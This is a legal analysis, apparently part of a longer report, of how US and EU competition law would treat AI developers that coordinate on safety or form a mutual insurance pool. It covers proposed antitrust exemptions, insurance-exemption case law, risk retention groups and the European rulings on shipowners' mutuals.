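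1. Companies could exchange information or assistance to reduce certain serious AI risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and the theft of models.
2. Companies could exchange information or assistance to coordinate delays or limits on training, testing or releasing AI. They would have to tell the Attorney General beforehand which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict.

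The second part goes well beyond sharing threat data. It protects exchanges made to coordinate a delay but does not directly state that companies may carry out the delay. The requirement to give notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that Congress would mean to allow the delay, but a court would have to decide.

To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to act in good faith and for the permitted purpose, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they exchanged could serve another purpose. If Google used a joint safety review to learn about OpenAI's plans for a new product, it could lose its protection. A customer could still sue, and the developers would then have to prove that the exemption applied.

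The first part would not permit boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. A mutual could rely on it when members warned one another about a containment failure, but not when they agreed to cut off a member that refused to fix such a failure. Latta's version would also let the Justice Department or the FTC ask a court to stop an information exchange that was not in good faith or that unreasonably harmed competition.

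Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for a House version introduced the same day.

The defence bill seemed the more likely route because Congress passes one every year. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on 15 September that the Banks-Schiff proposal had become part of the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Being in the bill did not make the exemption law, and in mid-November the Chamber's panel was still debating whether Congress should create one.

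### What existing protections cover

Developers also lack up-to-date general guidance. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described some arrangements they would normally not challenge. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral. Comments closed in May, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported on 1 July that the agencies were still working on the new version. Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and the experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for it two months later.

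A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned activity. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. If five developers described a common containment test in detail and received a favourable letter, the department would be unlikely to sue them over the test. But the letter would cover only what they had described, and the department could change its mind. Customers and state governments could still sue, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. Just Security also points out that the process often takes months, which is too slow when developers need to respond to an attack.

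The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private lawsuits. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to joint production and to organisations that develop standards. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses. In the earlier example, the developers would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

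The Act would suit a joint laboratory that studied how to contain AI agents. In general it does not cover agreements that restrict how the companies market their own products or what other research they do, so it would not cover a joint delay. Its protection for standards organisations does not extend to the companies that take part. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, might qualify for this protection if its procedures were open and balanced, but the three companies would still be exposed to triple damages.

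In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Woodward has mentioned the statement as a possible model for AI. According to Mondaq, it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. Like a business review letter, it gives the agencies' view of the law and cannot stop a private lawsuit.

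These protections would cover much of what a mutual needs to do, including research, common tests and warnings after an incident, but they would do little to protect a mutual that made its members delay training.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member countries. Its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development, so a joint slowdown in AI development is an obvious target. The ban applies to American companies if their agreement affects the European market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $40 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion.

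The ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission's acting head of competition stressed this point when discussing pricing software. Developers that privately shared their training plans and then slowed down could break Article 101 even if none had promised to slow down.

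The European Commission has already punished an agreement to limit technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. A safety agreement between AI developers would also limit technical development, though it would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one.

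Article 101 has an exception that gives developers more room to argue for safety than they have in the United States. Companies must show that:

1. their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
3. the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary; and
4. it leaves enough competition in the market.

For a joint six-month delay, developers could argue that users would get safer models and that no company could wait alone without losing ground to its rivals. The second point would be their best argument for the third condition, but they would also have to explain why common tests or government rules would not be enough. The fourth condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer took part, although they could still compete on price and on the models they already sold.

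Common standards are easier to defend. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone can help develop it, the process is transparent, companies can obtain it on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. A mutual that made its standard a condition of coverage would not meet the last requirement, so it would need to justify the standard by its effects. An exemption from Congress would not change this because it would have no force in European courts.

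## How competition law treats insurance pools

If the frontier developers want every company to seal its test environments, they could agree on this directly or form a mutual that makes it a condition of coverage. Forming a mutual is probably less safe legally than it looks. American antitrust law partly exempts insurance, but the exemption protects the activity of insuring, and many of a mutual's safety rules would probably fall outside it. In Europe, the special exemption for insurance pools ended in 2017.

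### Why American insurers have an exemption

In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that selling an insurance policy was not commerce between states. For the next 75 years insurers assumed that federal antitrust law did not apply to them. The Court reversed itself in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters* (1944), in which prosecutors accused fire insurers of fixing rates and using boycotts to make other insurers join them. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023) reproduces. Conduct escapes federal antitrust law under the Act if it meets three conditions:

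1. It is part of the "business of insurance".
2. State law regulates it.
3. It does not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation.

Congress removed most of this protection from health insurance in 2021 but kept it for property and casualty insurance, which includes the liability cover an AI mutual would sell.

Courts read the exemption narrowly. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, concluded that the exemption could protect only rate setting, other functions unique to insurance, and activities directly tied to the relationship between insurer and policyholder (GAO 2005). Conduct outside the exemption may still be legal, but a court will judge it by the same antitrust rules as any other agreement.

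### What counts as the business of insurance

The leading case, *Group Life & Health v. Royal Drug* (1979), concerned Blue Shield, a Texas insurer. Its policyholders paid $2 for a prescription at any pharmacy that had signed an agreement with the insurer, and Blue Shield reimbursed the pharmacy for what it had paid for the drug. A pharmacy that bought a drug for $5 and normally sold it for $10 would receive only $7. Eighteen owners of independent pharmacies sued, claiming that the agreements fixed prices.

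Blue Shield replied that the agreements helped it provide cheap insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agreements were not the "business of insurance", because they only reduced what Blue Shield had to pay and did not spread policyholders' risk, as insurance does. If every saving counted as insurance, the exemption would also cover an insurer's deals with landlords and car repair shops.

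In a footnote, the Court distinguished underwriting a risk from reducing it. This distinction is awkward for an AI mutual, because its safety rules exist to reduce risk. If a containment rule halved a developer's 1% annual chance of a $9 billion claim, the mutual would save an expected $45 million a year. Everyone would benefit, but the rule would not spread the remaining risk any more widely.

*Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982) is even closer to what a mutual would do. A health insurer asked a committee of ten practising chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their charges reasonable. One of the chiropractors they had criticised sued, alleging a conspiracy to fix prices. He also said that the committee's members used antiquated techniques and wanted to impose them on more innovative competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court considered three questions, none of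 which is decisive alone:

1. Does the practice transfer or spread a policyholder's risk?
2. Is it an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder?
3. Is it limited to companies in the insurance industry?

All three criteria weighed against the committee. The risk had already passed to the insurer when it sold the policy, and patients cared about whether the insurer paid rather than who had advised it. The chiropractors on the committee were also outside the insurance industry, and their reviews could restrict competition in their own profession.

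Three justices dissented, arguing that settling claims is central to insurance and that few insurers can afford to employ experts in every field. They also predicted that professionals would stop reviewing one another's work for fear of being sued. An AI mutual would also need outside experts.

### What counts as a boycott

In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of conspiring to cut back standard business liability policies, for example by removing cover for pollution. Hartford and Allstate had failed to persuade the association that writes the standard policies. They and two other insurers then allegedly got reinsurers to refuse to reinsure the old policies until the association gave in.

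In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a boycott narrowly, by five votes to four. Justice Scalia illustrated the definition with Captain Charles Boycott, the English land agent in Ireland for whom boycotts are named. If his tenants had only refused to renew their leases until he cut the rent, they would have been bargaining jointly over the leases. They boycotted him by also refusing to sell him food, which had nothing to do with the leases.

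By the same reasoning, reinsurers could jointly refuse to reinsure a policy whose terms they disliked, but it would be a boycott if they also refused to reinsure the same company's unrelated policies. The plaintiffs had alleged enough of this conduct for most of their claims to continue. The four justices in the minority would have counted more joint refusals as boycotts, including some that concerned only the disputed terms.

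*St. Paul Fire & Marine v. Barry* (1978) was an earlier example of a boycott in insurance. Doctors in Rhode Island claimed that when St. Paul, their malpractice insurer, changed its terms, three other insurers refused to sell them any cover in order to force them to accept the new terms. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed. The other insurers had allegedly rejected the doctors because they were St. Paul's customers, a reason unrelated to how risky they were to insure.

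### Applying the tests to an AI mutual

The rulings above are settled law, but no court has applied them to an AI mutual, so what follows is inference.

In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a jointly owned company's decisions can count as agreements among its owners when the owners have competing interests. The case concerned a company that the league's teams had formed to license their logos. Developers voting on a mutual's board would also have competing interests, so their safety rules would need either the insurance exemption or a defence under ordinary antitrust law.

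**Pooling losses** has the strongest claim to the exemption, because it spreads risk through a contract between an insurer and its policyholders. The owners' being AI companies should not matter, since *Hartford* confirmed that the Act protects an activity and not a type of company. *Hartford* also held that American insurers do not lose the exemption just by acting together with foreign reinsurers, so a mutual could probably buy reinsurance from Munich Re and keep the exemption.

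In 1945, Congress was most anxious to protect premium setting, because small insurers could not judge risks accurately without sharing data. A mutual could probably collect its members' loss records and charge them according to risk. But its actuaries might estimate that each additional million users adds $1 million a year to a developer's expected claims, and the members might vote to charge $50 million instead so that nobody expands too quickly. A court would probably treat that premium as a limit on output, because it would have the same effect.

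**Audits** are harder to classify. An audit done before the mutual sells a policy helps it decide whether to accept the risk and what to charge. The chiropractors' reviews did not serve that purpose. State insurance commissioners also asked Congress to protect a list of activities that included joint inspections, but the final Act left out the list, so it is only modest evidence of what Congress meant. The duty to fix any problems an audit finds would be part of the policy, but it would work by reducing risk, so a court could rule either way.

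Incident reviews by rivals' engineers would be much more like *Pireno*. An OpenAI engineer reviewing a new training method at Google might, like the chiropractors, favour the older method her own company uses. The mutual would have a better case if its own staff did the review, because the Supreme Court distinguished outside advice from claims work done entirely within the insurance industry.

Expelling a member would probably not be a boycott if the member had broken a condition related to the risk. A mutual that refuses to insure a developer with leaky test environments is objecting to the risk it would have to cover. The expulsion would become part of a boycott if the members also agreed not to sell the developer computing power. The mutual would also be in legal trouble if it persuaded commercial insurers to reject every developer it had expelled, as in the Rhode Island case. Each insurer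 could still read the published audit and decide for itself whether to insure the developer.

**Making cover depend on delaying a model** would be the hardest to defend. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic has suggested that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A mutual's auditors could verify that they had, and the mutual could withdraw cover from any developer that went ahead. Although this condition would be part of an insurance policy, it would mainly limit what rivals produce. The Supreme Court warned in *Pireno* about arrangements that restrict competition outside insurance, which a joint delay would do directly.

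A mutual would have a better argument for refusing to cover a particular model until it passed a containment test, because the test would concern that model's risk and a well-prepared developer could pass it quickly. If the law made insurance compulsory, however, the developer could not release the model until it passed, so a court would examine the condition more closely.

| What the mutual does | What it resembles | Likely to be exempt? |
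|---|---|---|
| Shares members' losses | Insurance | Yes |
| Charges premiums based on risk | Insurance | Yes |
| Sets premiums to discourage growth | A limit on output | No |
| Has its own staff audit applicants | Mostly insurance | Probably |
| Requires members to fix faults | Partly insurance, partly a joint standard | Uncertain |
| Has rivals' engineers review incidents | The chiropractors' committee | Probably not |
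| Expels a member for breaking a condition related to the risk | Mostly insurance | Probably |
| Persuades others not to deal with that member | A boycott | No |
| Covers only developers that join a delay | A limit on output | Probably not |

### Insuring across state lines

The exemption also requires state regulation, and how states regulate the mutual depends partly on how the developers set it up. They could form a risk retention group under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986. The group gets a licence in one state and can then insure its members throughout the country. The United States Code's *Risk retention groups* lets the licensing state regulate how the group is formed and run. Other states keep narrower powers, such as collecting premium taxes and enforcing their laws on unfair treatment of claims.

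The members of a risk retention group must own it and face similar liabilities because of their work, according to FindLaw's *Risk Retention Groups*. The group also cannot exclude anyone solely to give its members a competitive advantage. Five AI developers could probably meet these requirements and form a group in Vermont, for example, to insure one another against liability claims in California. The group could cover claims by outsiders, such as a hospital that a runaway AI agent had shut down, but it could not use the Liability Risk Retention Act to insure the developers' own data centres.

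The Act overrides state insurance law but not federal antitrust law, so a risk retention group has no special permission to fix prices or delay products. Its members also give up the protection of state guaranty funds, which pay some claims when an ordinary insurer fails. A group with only five members would therefore need plenty of capital.

Forming a risk retention group might even weaken the mutual's antitrust exemption. In *FTC v. Travelers Health Association* (1960), a Nebraska insurer sent allegedly misleading advertisements to people in other states. It argued that Nebraska's regulation barred the Federal Trade Commission from acting. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Act relies on regulation by the states where the conduct takes place and has its effects.

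A customer in California might therefore argue that Vermont's regulation of the mutual does not count, and that the 1986 Act prevents California from regulating it properly. The mutual could reply that California keeps some powers over it and that courts have often accepted fairly light state regulation. It is unclear which argument would win. The developers could reduce the risk by getting an ordinary insurance licence in each state where they operate, but would then have to follow several sets of rules.

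States have their own antitrust laws, and a federal exemption does not block them. California's matters most because several leading AI developers are headquartered there. In 1988, California voters ended most of insurers' exemption from the state's antitrust law.

### The European decisions on shipowners' mutuals

The closest European precedents concern the P&I clubs, the shipowners' mutuals that share large claims. The European Commission has examined them three times under the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

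In 1985 the Commission considered the clubs' rules limiting how far one club could undercut another to win over a shipowner. The clubs revised the rules, and the Commission then exempted them for ten years. Some limit was defensible because sharing claims creates moral hazard among the clubs.

The Commission raised new objections in 1997 and reached a decision in April 1999. It accepted that sharing claims did not restrict competition, because no club could offer such high cover alone. But it made the clubs change two other practices:

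- The clubs had all offered the same maximum cover of about $18 billion, which was more than many shipowners wanted to pay for. They cut it to about $4.25 billion.
- The limits on undercutting had applied to the whole premium, including the part that paid for a club's own administration. The clubs agreed to compete freely on that part, and the Commission exempted the revised rules for another ten years.

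In 2010 the Commission began investigating whether the clubs shut out other insurers by sharing claims and buying reinsurance together. It closed the case in 2012 because the evidence had not confirmed its concerns, but it did not rule that the clubs' agreements were lawful.

These decisions should help an AI mutual defend sharing losses among its members. None of them could insure a $500 billion catastrophe alone, although Alphabet could probably pay for a $10 billion accident without help. The 1999 objection to uniform cover suggests that a mutual should let members choose among several limits. If it made every member buy $10 billion of cover, a small developer that needed only $2 billion might complain.

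The decisions provide much less support for safety rules that slow AI development. The Commission was concerned with competition between the clubs as insurers, and the rules it approved did not limit how many ships an owner could run. A mutual that delayed its members' models would restrict competition in the members' main business. That restriction would have to meet the general conditions for an exemption, including leaving enough competition in the market.

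### The end of Europe's insurance exemption

For more than two decades the EU also had an insurance block exemption, a regulation that approved whole categories of agreement in advance. Its last version covered shared loss statistics and certain insurance pools. A pool covering a new risk could qualify for three years regardless of its market share, while other pools had to stay below a market share limit.

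The exemption expired on 31 March 2017, so companies must now assess for themselves whether a pool complies with the general ban, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. Even before then, a mutual formed by AI developers might not have qualified. Catastrophic AI liability might have counted as a new risk, but the regulation covered pools formed by insurers.

Until 2010 the block exemption also covered insurers' joint standards for security devices such as locks and alarms. The Commission dropped this part because such standards are not specific to insurance. *Royal Drug* supports similar reasoning in the United States. In both places, a court or regulator would probably judge a safety standard mainly by its effect on competition in AI, even if an insurer wrote it.

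### Safeguards and what they cost

A mutual could reduce its antitrust risk through how it handles data, admits members and makes decisions. No court has said that the following safeguards would be enough, and some of them would make the safety rules harder to enforce.

The pool could let only independent staff see members' confidential information. This would make it harder for developers to learn one another's release dates, and it would move incident reviews away from the *Pireno* model. The reviews would lose some of the rivals' expertise, but the staff could recover part of it by asking members' engineers general questions, such as how to detect a certain kind of escape, without revealing which company had suffered one.

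The mutual could publish objective standards and apply them to everyone. A developer that lost its cover could then check whether the mutual had treated its rivals the same way. But developers could also prepare for the exact test. To prevent this, the mutual could publish the requirement and the pass mark but keep the test questions secret. An outside auditor could confirm that the mutual had tested every member equally.

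Open admission would answer the charge that the largest developers had formed a private club. The mutual could still require applicants to fix safety problems and charge dangerous ones more. But a flat entry contribution of $1 billion would exclude most small developers however safe they were, so contributions should depend on how much risk each developer brings. Open admission could also improve enforcement, because the mutual has no influence over a company it has turned away.

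A right of appeal would protect members from rivals who wanted to expel them for commercial reasons. It would not make an otherwise illegal expulsion legal, but it would produce a record of the mutual's reasons. However, a reckless developer might stay insured for months while its appeal continued.

The mutual could deal with this by raising the developer's retention as soon as the developer appealed. In the earlier example of five members and a $10 billion accident, if the retention is $1 billion, the developer at fault pays $2.8 billion and each of the other members pays $1.8 billion. If the retention were $5 billion, the developer would pay $6 billion and each of the others would pay $1 billion. The developer would still have some cover, but it would have a much stronger reason to be careful.

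Finally, the mutual could avoid setting any rules on its members' prices or output. This would remove its greatest legal risk and still let it do most of its work, including audits, incident reports, containment tests and surcharges. However, it could not then organise an agreement to slow or stop development, even if its members came to believe that no available safeguard could make the next generation of models safe. It could only tell each member that it would not cover those models.

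A state government could make a delay easier to defend. Private companies can escape federal antitrust liability when a state clearly authorises a restriction on competition and state officials actively supervise it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court refused to protect the board because no state official had supervised that decision. So if California authorised an AI mutual to delay models, public officials would need the power to review and reject any delay.
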